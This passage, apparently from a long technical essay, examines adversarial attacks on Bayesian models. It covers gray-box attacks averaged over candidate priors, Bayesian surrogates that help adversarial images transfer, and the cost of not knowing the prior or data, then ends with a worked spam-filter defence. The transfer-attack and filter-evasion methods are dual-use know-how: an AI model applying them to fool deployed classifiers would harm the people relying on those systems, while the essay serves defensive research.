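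The attack itself needs only modest extra computation, as Arce and colleagues say, but the attacker first has to fit a posterior for every candidate, which for K neural networks means K rounds of inference. They also suggest replacing the list of candidates with a continuous family, such as every prior variance between 0.1 and 10. This is easy in the regression because each posterior has a formula. For a neural network, the attacker would have to fit a new posterior for each variance drawn or use a grid of a few values.

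All five of their gray-box tests use a single surrogate, so they provide no evidence on how well the averaged attack works.

The same idea extends to poisoning, although Naveiro and colleagues consider only an attacker who knows the prior. Suppose the attacker wants to change the posterior average of a feature h and has several candidate priors. Raising the weight of record j changes the average of h, across the candidates, at the rate

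Σ qᵢ Covᵢ(h(θ), log p(dⱼ | θ))

The attacker has to compute each covariance within one candidate's posterior. Pooling draws from different candidates first would add the covariance between candidates, as if changing the record also changed the defender's choice of prior.

### The weights are about the defender

Arce and colleagues say that their formula closely mirrors Bayesian model averaging, a standard method for combining several models of the same data. The formulas look alike, but the weights mean different things. Ordinary model averaging starts with a probability for each model and updates it on the data:

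p(Mᵢ | D) ∝ p(D | Mᵢ) p(Mᵢ)

The factor p(D | Mᵢ), called the evidence, is the probability that the model assigned to the data before being fitted to them. Multiplying by it lowers the weight of models that predicted the data badly. The attacker shouldn't make this update, because a defender who chose a bad prior still uses that prior.

The difference can be very large. In the two-input regression with ten records, suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated and the data fit the true coefficients, −1 and 2, exactly. The attacker is 90% sure that the defender used a prior variance of 0.01 and gives 10% to a variance of 1. The evidence favours the wider prior by about 76 million to one, so ordinary model averaging would give the narrow one almost no weight. But a defender with the narrow prior has posterior means of about −0.09 and 0.18, a tenth of those from the wide prior. Against this defender,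 an attacker who used the evidence would plan for the larger coefficients and achieve a tenth of the intended change.

An attacker can make the same mistake by treating the prior variance as another unknown parameter and running a single Markov chain over everything. The chain would update the variance using the data and so produce the weights of ordinary model averaging.

The attacker can still learn something about the defender's choice of prior from the data. If the defender probably compared several priors and kept the one that predicted best, the attacker should give more weight to priors that predict well. But this extra weight depends on a belief about how the defender works, and the attacker has to add it deliberately.

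### When the data are unknown too

The averaged formula conditions every candidate on the same data D, so the attacker must have the defender's records. An attacker who doesn't has to average over possible datasets as well:

p̄(y | x′) = Σ qᵢ ∫ p(y | x′, Mᵢ, D′) b(D′) dD′

Here b(D′) is the attacker's belief about the dataset. The attacker draws a dataset, fits the candidate to it, and then draws parameters. If the attacker already has some of the records, they include those in every simulated dataset and simulate only the rest.

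Averaging over simulated datasets is in one case the same as using a single surrogate. Suppose the attacker knows the prior and likelihood, has a third of the records, and simulates the missing outcomes from the model fitted to that third. The defender's posterior, averaged over all the simulated datasets, is then exactly the posterior from the third alone, because the average of what someone will believe after seeing new data equals what they believe now.

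However, this average is too wide to describe the defender's actual model. If the defender has 700 records and the attacker has 233, the surrogate's epistemic variance is about three times the defender's at every input. About two-thirds of the surrogate's variance comes from not knowing the missing records, which the defender has. The attacker will therefore overestimate how far an altered input can raise the defender's stated uncertainty.

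### Fooling the averaged model or minimising the average loss

The defender uses one of the candidates, but the averaged attack is aimed at a mixture of them. So an input can move the mixture exactly to the target and still miss it under every candidate.

Suppose the predictive mean is the input times a slope, and the slope is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The attacker wants a prediction of 2. The averaged model has a slope of 2, so x′ = 1 hits the target exactly. But the defender's prediction will be either 1 or 3, and the squared error is 1 in both cases. The attacker could instead minimise the expected squared error,

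½(x′ − 2)² + ½(3x′ − 2)² = 5x′² − 8x′ + 4

which is smallest at x′ = 0.8. There the defender predicts 0.8 or 2.4, and the expected squared error is 0.8.

The two objectives differ by the variance of the predictions across candidates:

Σ qᵢ(Gᵢ − G*)² = (Ḡ − G*)² + Σ qᵢ(Gᵢ − Ḡ)²

Attacking the averaged model minimises only the first term on the right, whereas the average loss also penalises inputs where the candidates disagree. If the slope has mean m and variance v, the input that minimises the average loss is mG*/(m² + v), while the averaged model gives G*/m. The difference is negligible when the slope is known to within a few percent. When the mean slope is zero, the best choice is x′ = 0, as in the earlier example of a correlation with unknown sign. The averaged model then has no slope for the attacker to use.

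Minimising the average loss requires only a small change to the algorithm. At each step, the attacker draws one candidate and uses it for both factors of the gradient, but still draws the parameters separately for each factor. If the attacker instead draws a separate candidate for each factor, the attack targets the averaged model.

For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the matching result is an inequality:

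KL(p_A ‖ Σ qᵢpᵢ) ≤ Σ qᵢ KL(p_A ‖ pᵢ)

It holds because −log is convex, so its value at an average is at most the average of its values. The gap is the average of log p̄(y) − Σ qᵢ log pᵢ(y) over outcomes drawn from the target.

This gap can badly mislead an attacker who targets the model's uncertainty. Suppose the noise variance is 1, the slope is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the attacker wants the predictive distribution to be normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The table compares leaving the input at 0 with moving it to 1.

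| Input | Variance of the averaged model | Variance of the defender's model | Divergence of the averaged model | Average divergence of the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The attack looks almost perfect on the averaged model, but the defender's stated uncertainty hasn't changed, and the prediction is off by 1 in a direction the attacker couldn't foresee.

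An attacker facing one defender should therefore minimise the average loss, as the gray-box attacker did in the Gaussian study. If the defender combines the candidates, the attacker should target the averaged model instead. The two approaches agree when the attacker's goal is linear in the prediction, such as raising the predictive mean as far as possible.

### Learning from the defender's outputs

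Arce and colleagues add that an attacker who sees the defender's outputs can update the weights. They don't say how, but Bayes' rule gives

new qᵢ ∝ qᵢ × (probability of the output if the defender uses candidate i)

The attacker needs to know how the defender turns a posterior into an output. If the defender reports the exact predictive mean, each candidate model gives one answer, so a single query can rule out all but one. If the defender averages over fresh posterior draws, the answer is noisy, and the attacker has to model that noise.

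In the regression example, suppose the attacker has the data and gives equal weight to prior variances of 1 and 1/2. They query the mean at (0, 1), and the defender answers each query with an average of ten draws. With ten records, the two priors imply answers of about 1.82 and 1.67, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.10, so two or three queries will typically give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right prior. With 700 records, the answers differ by only 0.003, and reaching the same odds takes about 100 queries. However, identifying the prior is then of little use to the attacker, because the attacks for the two priors are almost identical.

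An attacker who treats reported means as outcomes wastes information, because the predictive distribution describes a future outcome y, which varies far more than a reported mean. In the ten-record example, where y has a variance of about 1.1, this attacker would need almost 300 queries instead of two or three. Assuming too little noise makes the attacker too confident too soon. The weights can also concentrate on a wrong candidate if the defender's model isn't on the list.

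An attack is still gray-box if the attacker updates from outputs they happen to see, such as a rating agency's published scores. It becomes a query attack when the attacker chooses inputs to learn from the answers, and a black-box attack when the attacker starts with almost no knowledge of the candidates and relies almost entirely on the answers. *Black-Box Bayesian Adversarial Attack with Transferable Priors* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a black-box method that combines information from surrogates with up to 1,000 queries. It uses Bayesian optimisation, in which the attacker keeps a belief about how the model's scores respond to each change and uses it to pick the next query. Because this belief is about the scores themselves, the attacker doesn't need to work out the defender's prior or posterior.

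### Bayesian surrogates for ordinary networks

Most research on transfer is about attacks on ordinary neural networks with one fixed set of weights. But some of the strongest methods use a Bayesian surrogate, whose posterior represents the attacker's uncertainty about those weights.

In *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who knows the target's architecture and training data but not its weights. Training starts from random weights and uses random batches of data, so the attacker can't predict the final weights. Gubri and colleagues argue, citing others' experiments, that the final weights are distributed roughly like a Bayesian posterior. The prior again corresponds to the penalty on large weights, here called weight decay. With weight decay of strength λ and N training examples, the prior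 variance is 1/(Nλ), so the attacker only needs to know λ to set the prior.

The attacker samples networks by adding noise to ordinary training and periodically raising the learning rate, which pushes the weights towards a new solution. Each step of the attack uses the gradient of one sampled network, so a larger collection doesn't slow the attack. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the attack matched one using an ensemble of four to six separately trained networks, which took 2.5 to 3.5 times as much computation to train.

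When the target's architecture is unknown, Gubri and colleagues weight each candidate by its evidence, as in ordinary model averaging. This has the problem described above, because the evidence measures how well an architecture explains the data, while the attacker wants to know which one the target uses. The problem doesn't affect their results, because they assumed equal evidence for all architectures in their experiments. They left the target's architecture out of the surrogate and attacked with four others. Under an L∞ budget, the Bayesian surrogates fooled the ImageNet targets on 79% to 96% of images, compared with 50% to 82% for surrogates made of one ordinary network per architecture.

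In *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) put a normal distribution around the weights of a single trained network. They then fine-tune the network so that nearby weights also classify well, and finally learn the spread of the distribution with SWAG. The table gives the attack's average success against six other networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images.

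| Surrogate | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 43 |
| Normal distribution around its weights | 57 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 79 |
| The same, with the spread learned by SWAG | 83 |

On ImageNet the full method reached 91%, while the next best reached 72%. In the simplest version, Li and colleagues vary the distribution's width to see what transfers best, so it isn't strictly a posterior. They say estimating the real distribution of target models is nearly infeasible.

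They also wrongly treat minimising the average probability of the true class as equivalent to maximising the average loss. Suppose there are two classes and two equally likely target networks. For one altered image, both networks give the true class a probability of 45%, so both misclassify it. For another, one network gives 95% and the other gives 1%, so only one misclassifies it. The first image has the lower average probability, 45% against 48%, but the second has the higher average loss, 2.3 against 0.8, because the logarithmic loss rises steeply as the probability of the true class approaches zero. An attacker who maximises the average loss would therefore choose the second image, which fools only one network. Maximising the chance of success would require maximising the number of sampled networks that an image fools, but that number has no useful gradient.

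Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and tested them under the same conditions. The method of Li and colleagues did best overall among those that use several surrogates. Newer attacks build on this method. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, choose the attack's starting point by its average effect on networks sampled around a fine-tuned surrogate. They describe this as a local approximation "rather than an exact distribution over unknown victims".

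*Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) normally uses a second network to improve transfer. When the attacker has only one network, the method samples that network's weights to create a Bayesian version and uses it as the second. This still raised average success by 30% and 58% over the baselines. With a real second network, the gains shifted towards targets of the same family (convolutional networks or transformers), so guessing the architecture correctly still helps.

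A distribution around one ordinary network can't cover a target trained in a very different way. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) added random changes to the input as well as the weights. This raised average success from 56% to 75% against ten ordinary ImageNet networks, several of them transformers, but only from 11% to 13% against five networks trained to resist attacks. Fine-tuning the surrogate to tolerate larger input changes, which resembles that kind of training, raised one version's success from 14% to 23% against the resistant networks but lowered it from 74% to 47% against the ordinary ones. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained therefore has to choose which kind of network to prepare for.

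## How much does an attacker lose by not knowing the prior, the data or the architecture?

Arce and colleagues ran two sets of gray-box experiments, with different results. Some kinds of missing knowledge barely weakened the attacks on the neural network that predicts wine quality. In the two-input regression, missing knowledge weakened attacks on the mean and made attacks on the uncertainty fail entirely.

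### The wine network

The winery again wants to raise the expected value of a bottle from about 1.4 to 3. It computes the altered measurements on a surrogate network, and Arce and colleagues then test them on the real network. The table gives the distance from the target for an L2 budget of 0.5.

| What the attacker lacks | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box) | close to 0 |
| The architecture | close to 0 |
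| The four least predictive inputs | 0.43 |
| Two-thirds of the training data | 0.73 |
| The four most predictive inputs | 1.36 |

The starting distance from the target is about 1.6. If the last three attacks fell short of the target, they closed about 73%, 54% and 15% of that distance. Arce and colleagues call even the last one "reasonably effective", which seems generous. But the distances don't show whether an attack fell short or overshot, and overshooting would matter little to a winery that wanted a value of 3 and got 3.43.

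For attacks on the whole distribution, the target had twice the original mean and standard deviation. Only the attacker with the seven worst inputs did clearly worse than the white-box attacker, ending at a divergence of 19.63. Without an attack, the linear wine regression had an average divergence of about 20 from a similar target, so this attack probably achieved very little.

The attacker with the seven best inputs did slightly better than the white-box attacker at small budgets. The white-box attacker could have chosen the same altered measurements, so the white-box search must have missed a better attack. Other small differences in this experiment may also be due to imperfect search.

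The evidence is also thin because Arce and colleagues ran each setting four times, with only small changes to the search's starting point between runs. We therefore can't infer from the spread of the results what would happen with a different third of the data or a different substitute architecture.

The result for the unknown architecture is the one most likely to depend on the setting. Two small networks with 11 inputs, fitted to the same data on thousands of wines, are likely to make similar predictions. Image classifiers can differ much more, and the attacks that Wang and colleagues computed on ResNet-50 mostly failed against a vision transformer.

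In the tests with missing inputs, the attacker neither knows about an input nor can change it. In the two-input regression with coefficients −1 and 2, an attacker who can change only x₀ gets at most 45% of the largest possible shift in the mean, even with full knowledge of the model. If the inputs are uncorrelated, an attacker who doesn't know x₁ exists does just as well.

An attacker who doesn't know about a correlated feature can move the prediction in the wrong direction. Suppose the defender's model has slopes of −1 for x₀ and 2 for x₁, and the two features have a correlation of 0.8. A surrogate fitted to x₀ alone then has a slope of −1 + 0.8 × 2 = 0.6. An attacker who uses it to raise the prediction will increase x₀, and the prediction will fall.

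### The two-input regression

In the second experiment, the attacker fits a surrogate to a fresh dataset from the same process and assumes a prior variance of 1/2 instead of 1.

When the goal was to raise the predictive mean from −0.5 to 3, the gray-box attack did about as well as the white-box one for budgets up to about 0.3 and clearly worse beyond that. When the goal was to quadruple the variance without changing the mean, no gray-box attack succeeded at any budget. Arce and colleagues take this as a sign of how "security through obscurity" could help a defender. But the attacker lacked both the prior and the data, and the paper doesn't give the size of the attacker's own dataset.

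### Why attacks on the mean survive a poor surrogate

When the target is out of reach, the attacker spends the whole budget, and only the direction of the move matters. A white-box attacker with an L2 budget moves along μ_n, the defender's posterior mean, and shifts the prediction by ε‖μ_n‖. A gray-box attacker moves along the surrogate's posterior mean μ_s instead. The share of the white-box effect that remains is

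(μ_s·μ_n) / (‖μ_s‖ ‖μ_n‖)

which is the cosine of the angle between the two. For μ_n = (−1, 2) and μ_s = (−0.2, 1.2), it is about 0.96. The surrogate has one coefficient wrong by a factor of five and the other by 40%, but the attacker loses only 4% of the effect.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives this rule for models in general, with the gradients of the two models' losses in place of μ_s and μ_n. The rule holds as long as the defender's loss is approximately linear over the distance the attacker moves.

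Errors in the surrogate can matter even less under other norms. To attack a linear regression under an L∞ budget, the attacker needs only the sign of each coefficient. Under an L1 budget, the attacker needs to know only which coefficient has the largest absolute value, and its sign. The surrogate in the example gets all of these right, so the attacker would lose nothing.

A surrogate as badly aligned as (−0.2, 1.2) is also unusual. Suppose the defender has n records and the attacker has n′ different ones, the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the noise variance is 1. With two inputs, the average loss from not having the defender's data is about

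(1/n + 1/n′) / (2‖β‖²)

where β is the vector of true coefficients. This comes to 2% if each side has ten records and 0.03% if each has 700. Every extra input adds another direction in which the surrogate can be wrong. With 100 inputs, 700 records on each side and the same ‖β‖, the loss would be about 3%.

The cosine is a less reliable guide for neural networks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) measures alignment by the average cosine over a set of images, but notes that this includes every pixel, even the many that defences trained for robustness suppress. Demontis and colleagues note that a flexible surrogate's loss can have peaks that would vanish if the attacker retrained it on a different sample. An attack that climbs such a peak may not transfer. They find that simpler surrogates usually work better for this reason, so an attacker who doesn't know the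 architecture may lose little by choosing a simple one.

Once the budget is large enough to reach the target, the length of μ_s matters too. The attacker stops when the surrogate predicts 3, but the defender's prediction is then different. For the input (0.5, 0), the defender predicts −0.5. The white-box attacker raises this prediction to 3 with a budget of 1.57. With the same budget, the attacker who uses (−0.2, 1.2) raises it to about 2.8. The surrogate still predicts less than 3 at that point, so if the budget allows it, this attacker keeps going and raises the defender's prediction to about 4.9.

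This matches what Arce and colleagues found: the gray-box attack fell behind only after the white-box attack had reached its target. (Their white-box attack reached it at about 0.3 instead of 1.57, a difference unrelated to the attacker's knowledge.) An attacker who wants the highest possible prediction never stops early, so loses only the 4%.

### Why attacks on uncertainty fail sooner

To raise the variance without changing the mean, the attacker has to move at right angles to μ_n. If the surrogate's μ_s points in a different direction from μ_n, the mean shifts in proportion to the sine of the angle between them. For small angles, the sine grows quickly while the cosine hardly changes.

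Suppose the defender has ten records, a posterior precision of 11 in every direction and μ_n = (−1, 2). The attacker starts from (0.43, 0.33) with a budget of 2. The target has the same mean and four times the variance. The table compares the white-box attacker with one who moves at right angles to (−0.2, 1.2).

| | Variance | Change in mean | Divergence from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.03 | 0 | 0.81 |
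| White-box | 1.58 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Gray-box | 1.56 | −1.3 | 0.88 |

The gray-box attacker raises the variance almost as much as the white-box attacker does, but also moves the mean so far that the divergence is higher than with no attack. An attack on the mean using the same surrogate, which is misaligned by 17 degrees, would have kept 96% of its effect.

This probably explains part of the failure that Arce and colleagues report, but perhaps not all of it. Two samples of ten records typically give posterior means about 11 degrees apart, and with a gap of that size the attacker would lose only about half of the reduction in divergence.

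The attacker's dataset could also have been too large. A surrogate fitted to 700 records has almost no epistemic uncertainty, so the attacker would have almost no gradient to follow, even if the defender had only ten records and was easy to attack. An attacker who knows how many records the defender has could avoid this by fitting the surrogate to the same number.

### The effect of the prior alone

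Neither explanation involves the prior. To see what the prior does by itself, suppose the attacker has the defender's data and gets only the prior wrong. Let the noise variance be 1, let XᵀX = cI, where I is the identity matrix and c is roughly the number of records, and let the defender's prior have mean zero and precision λ in every direction. Then

μ_n = XᵀY / (c + λ)

An attacker who guesses a precision of λ′ gets XᵀY / (c + λ′), which points in the same direction as the true precision would give. An attack that uses the whole budget is therefore identical to the white-box attack, however bad the guess.

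If the attacker aims at a value y* within reach, only the length of the step changes. The attacker picks an input for which the surrogate predicts y*, and the defender's prediction there is

y* (c + λ′) / (c + λ)

In the experiment, λ was 1, λ′ was 2 and y* was 3. The attack reached 3.27 with c = 10 and 3.004 with c = 700.

Assuming the wrong prior also does little to stop an attacker from manipulating the uncertainty. With c = 10, an attacker who wants a variance of 4 would move the input to a distance of 6.0 from the origin instead of 5.7, and the variance would rise to 4.27.

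Not having the data hurts the attacker more. The table shows how far an attack aimed at 3 typically misses when it starts from the origin and each side has the same number of records.

| What the attacker gets wrong | 10 records | 700 records |
|---|---|---|
| Prior precision of 2 instead of 1, same data | 0.27 | 0.004 |
| Different data, same prior | 0.6 | 0.07 |

With n records, the attacker's error from not knowing the prior shrinks as 1/n, but the error from not knowing the data shrinks only as 1/√n. So the regression experiment, which changed both together, is not evidence that hiding the prior alone protects a model. When Carreau and colleagues changed only the prior in their house-price poisoning test, the attacker lost almost nothing.

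The effects of not knowing the prior and not having the defender's data can interact. Suppose the defender has 700 records, the attacker has only ten, and both datasets fit the true coefficients exactly. An attacker who assumes a prior precision of 2 ends up at 3.6, compared with 3.3 using the defender's real prior and 3.0 using a flat prior. The real prior has almost no effect on the defender's posterior because the defender has 700 records, but it noticeably shrinks the coefficients of a surrogate fitted to ten. An attacker with little data could therefore do worse with the defender's real prior than with a flat one.

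### How fast a prior fades

Statisticians have studied this fading in much more general settings. Ley, Reinert and Swan (2015), in *Distances between nested densities*, compare the posterior under a given prior with the posterior from the data alone. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For n normal observations with known variance σ² and a normal prior on their mean, with mean μ and variance δ², the distance is at least

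σ² |x̄ − μ| / (nδ² + σ²)

where x̄ is the sample mean. If both variances are 1 and the sample mean is 2 away from the prior mean, this is 0.18 for ten observations and 0.003 for 700. Their upper bound for ten observations is only slightly higher, at 0.21. The formula also shows when a secret prior would matter more, which is when it is narrow and centred far from the data.

Ley and colleagues cover models with one parameter. Ghaderinezhad, Ley and Serrien (2020), in *The Wasserstein Impact Measure (WIM)*, extend the comparison to any two priors and to several parameters, using posterior samples to estimate the distance between the two posteriors. An attacker who has the data could use this method to check whether the defender's prior is worth learning, which it isn't if two very different priors give nearly the same posterior.

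*Normal approximation for the posterior in exponential families* (Fischer, Gaunt and colleagues, 2023) covers a broad class of models that includes the normal, Poisson and multinomial. As data accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal distribution that depends only on the data. The paper bounds the distance between the two and shows explicitly how the prior affects the bounds, which shrink like 1/√n under suitable conditions.

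### When a secret prior can protect

These results hold only when the data determine the parameters. In the earlier example, x₀ and x₁ were equal in every training record. If the defender's prior has mean (0, 1) and the attacker assumes (0, 0), the defender's predictive mean slopes equally along the line of the data and at right angles to it, but the attacker's surrogate slopes only along the line. The cosine between the two gradients is 0.71, so the attacker loses 29% of the effect. More records on that line would not reduce this loss.

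An attacker who doesn't know the prior can lose more when targeting the predictive uncertainty. If the attacker assumes a prior variance of 1/2 but the defender used 1, a move off the line that the attacker expects to raise the predictive variance to 4 raises it to 7.

Strong correlation causes a milder version of the same problem. With ten records, a correlation of 0.98 and data that fit the true coefficients exactly, an attacker who guesses a prior precision of 2 when the true value is 1 gets a posterior mean rotated by 11 degrees and loses 2% of the attack's effect. A guess of 0.01 rotates it by 43 degrees and loses 27%.

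Large neural networks have many directions in parameter space that the data barely constrain. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) concludes that when the dataset and the network grow in proportion, the predictive distribution doesn't narrow, probably because the prior never completely loses its influence. Not knowing the prior is therefore more likely to hinder an attack on a large network's uncertainty than an attack on a well-determined regression.

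The prior can strongly influence individual weights without dominating the predictions. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) found that some weights kept distributions much like their priors after training, but found no sign that the networks ignored the data. Many different settings of the weights can produce the same predictions, so a single weight can remain uncertain while the output is well determined.

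The most direct evidence on practical networks comes from *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026). Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin trained networks on three image datasets with four prior families (normal, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t) and several approximate inference methods. The prior family made little difference to predictive performance, and the inference method usually mattered more. A defender who hides only the prior family therefore probably gains little. But the experiments used fixed values for the priors' other settings, such as width. They also didn't include attacks on the networks, and equally accurate networks can have different gradients.

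They also varied the temperature, T. Defenders often make the posterior narrower than Bayes' rule implies by raising it to the power 1/T, with T below 1. In the regression, this leaves the posterior mean unchanged and multiplies the posterior covariance by T. An attacker who knows the prior and the data but not the temperature can still shift the predictive mean exactly as intended. But against a defender with ten records and T = 0.1, an attack meant to raise the predictive variance to 4 would raise it only to 1.3.

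## Which attacker should a defender plan for?

A defender rarely knows how much an attacker has found out about the model. When testing how much harm an attack could do, the defender should assume a white-box attacker, because secrets can leak and partial knowledge is often enough for a successful attack. When choosing between defences, the defender must also consider how often attacks happen and what real attackers are likely to do.

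### The case for assuming full knowledge

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Many people use a cipher, so its design is hard to keep secret and slow to replace, whereas a key is easy to change. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to many kinds of systems.

A Bayesian model has nothing that works like a cryptographic key. A defender can't replace a leaked posterior at will. If the two-input regression's posterior leaked and the defender refitted the model to 700 new records, an attack based on the old posterior would lose only about 0.03% of its effect on the mean. Even a rough copy of a posterior can be enough to shift a prediction, whereas decrypting a good cipher requires the exact key.

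Insiders can leak a model without the defender noticing. Some defenders, such as research groups, publish their data, prior and code themselves, so any reader could mount a white-box attack.

A white-box test is also easier to compare across studies. In their work on poisoning, Naveiro and colleagues call it "the natural benchmark for vulnerability to an informed attacker". A gray-box result depends on what the attacker believes. In the Arizona house-price test, the attack's divergence ranged from 38 to 310 as that belief varied.

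Defenders can still keep their training data secret. Doing so usually has few drawbacks, and it makes attacks on uncertainty harder. It is also consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, which is only that a defense should not rely on the secret.

### The case against

Few real attackers are likely to know the target model's posterior. The attacks on Bayesian models described so far were all researchers' simulations. Evidence from related fields suggests that attackers can do well with much less information.

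Redondo and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Protecting from Malware Obfuscation Attacks through Adversarial Risk Analysis*, tested a malware detector against metame, an open-source program that disguises malware by replacing some of its instructions with equivalent ones. This attack uses no gradients or other information about the detector, yet it reduced the detector's accuracy by about 31%.

An attacker using Metame knows less than a white-box attacker but can change far more of the input, because the malware only has to keep working. A white-box test that allows only small changes could miss this attack, so a defender has to plan for what attackers can change as well as what they know.

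Preparing for the worst case can also make a model less accurate when nobody attacks it. In *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. An undefended Bayesian network classified 96% of unaltered digits correctly, compared with 87% for one trained on attacked inputs (adversarial training). The usual drop in accuracy may be smaller, because they trained only on one-step attacks. On the wine data, the same kind of training raised the error on unaltered inputs only from 0.75 to 0.76.

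### Putting probabilities on the attacker

In adversarial risk analysis, which Ríos Insua, Ríos and Banks proposed in 2009, the defender plans for a range of possible attackers rather than a single one. The defender puts probabilities on the attacker's aims, costs and knowledge, then works out what each possible attacker would do, which gives a distribution over attacks. This is the reverse of the gray-box problem, where the attacker puts probabilities on the defender's model.

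The method replaces the game-theory assumption of common knowledge, under which each side knows the other's beliefs and preferences. The defender could then calculate exactly how the attacker would alter each input. Ríos Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives*, call their alternative "much more realistic". But it requires the defender to supply a distribution for everything assumed known under common knowledge.

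Allowing for an attacker requires only a small change to how a classifier predicts. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) explains that an ordinary classifier uses the probability of each class given that the original input was x′, while one that allows for an attacker uses the probability given that the input it received, possibly altered, was x′.

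### A spam filter, step by step

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) applied this to spam in *Adversarial classification*. Their filter records which words from a list appear in an email, and a spammer can add one word to make spam look legitimate. The spammer never alters legitimate emails, and the filter's training data are clean.

Suppose the list has only two words, "offer" and "meeting", and the defender has 1,000 past emails:

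| Words in the email | Spam | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 160 | 185 |
| "Offer" only | 300 | 15 |
| "Meeting" only | 20 | 200 |
| Both | 20 | 100 |

If an ordinary filter treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, it blocks emails containing only "offer" and delivers the rest. A spammer can get past it by adding "meeting".

The defender can allow for this as follows:

1. List every email that could have become the one received. An email with both words could be unaltered, or the spammer could have added either word.
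2. Estimate the probability that a spammer would have made each change.
3. Multiply each possible original's frequency among spam by that probability, and add up the results.
4. Block the email if the total, multiplied by the overall share of spam, is larger than the matching figure for legitimate email.

In symbols, the defender blocks x′ if

p(spam) Σ P(x → x′) p(x | spam) > p(legitimate) p(x′ | legitimate)

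where the sum runs over the possible originals x, and P(x → x′) is the probability that the spammer turns x into x′.

To find these probabilities, the defender solves the spammer's problem. In the simulations by Naveiro and colleagues, the spammer gains 5 if the email gets through, loses 5 if the filter blocks it, and loses another 0.5 for each word added. The spammer's utility is exp(0.5 × net gain), which favours taking risks. With these numbers, adding a word is worthwhile if it raises the chance of getting through by at least about 28%, for example from 10% to 13%.

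The defender doesn't know these numbers exactly, so it draws them from distributions. The gain and loss each have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while the cost and the risk coefficient each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. For each draw, the defender finds the spammer's best choice. It then estimates the probability of a particular change as the share of draws in which the spammer makes that change.

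### Beliefs about beliefs

The spammer's own estimate of the chance of being caught is harder to supply. It depends on what the spammer thinks the defender believes about spammers, which in turn depends on what the defender thinks the spammer believes, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues suggest continuing this reasoning until no information is left to use, then putting an uninformative distribution on whatever remains.

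In practice, they stop after one step. They assume the spammer's estimate is close to the share of spam among the emails that could have led to the one received, and put a beta distribution around that share. In the two-word example, an email with only "offer" could come from 460 spam emails or 15 legitimate ones, so the estimate is about 97%. For an email with both words, it is 340 out of 440, or about 77%. Adding "meeting" therefore raises the spammer's chance of getting through from about 3% to 23%. If the beta distributions are narrow, almost every simulated spammer adds it.

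The best filter can depend on how many steps ahead the defender plans. If nearly every spammer adds "meeting", almost no spam arrives with "offer" alone, so the filter should deliver emails with only "offer" and block those with both words. A spammer who works this out will stop adding "meeting". A defender who expects that should go back to the ordinary filter, which gives spammers a reason to add the word again.

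A defender who is unsure can do better than one who stops at either point. The table shows what happens to the 1,000 emails under three assumptions about spammers whose emails contain only "offer".

| Share the defender thinks add "meeting" | Spam blocked if they all add it | Spam blocked if none do | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 300 | 15 |
| Almost all | 320 | 20 | 100 |
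| Half | 320 | 320 | 115 |

The unsure defender blocks both kinds of email, and catches as much spam whichever way spammers behave. The price is more lost legitimate email.

### How the filter did on real emails

Naveiro and colleagues tested the method on 4,601 emails with a list of 54 words. After one-word attacks, an ordinary filter classified 76% of emails correctly and missed half the spam. The filter that modelled the spammer got 92% right and missed 18%. It also blocked only 1.9% of legitimate emails, compared with about 6.8% for the ordinary filter. (The paper prints 68%, but only 6.8% fits its accuracy figure.)

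Under two-word attacks, the ordinary filter missed all the spam in two other email collections, while the new filter missed 31% in one and 6% in the other.

More surprisingly, the new filter did better on attacked emails than the ordinary filter did on unaltered ones. Naveiro and colleagues point out that the simulated spammer almost always adds a word. An email that looks like unaltered spam is therefore probably legitimate, and the filter delivers it. This works only if spammers behave as expected. In the two-word example, if spammers don't add "meeting", a defender who was almost certain they would misses 280 more spam emails than the ordinary filter.

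The tests also favoured the defender, whose beliefs about the spammer's gains and costs were centred on the true values. Naveiro and colleagues varied the spammer's estimate of the chance of being caught, but not those gains and costs, and accuracy stayed above 87%. When the spammer's estimates were far from those the defender assumed, the new filter beat one that assumed common knowledge. When they were close, a defender who allowed for too much uncertainty did slightly worse.

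The simulated spammer knew the true chance of being caught, which Naveiro and colleagues call the worst case. But the same altered emails went to both filters, so the test doesn't show how the new filter would handle attacks designed against it.

The method also needs a lot of computation when attackers can make more changes. If they can add or remove any number of the 54 listed words, each email has 2⁵⁴ possible originals. In the one-word test, sampling only half the possible originals reduced accuracy from 91.9% to 90.5%, and sampling a tenth reduced it to 84.1%.

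### Extending the idea to other classifiers

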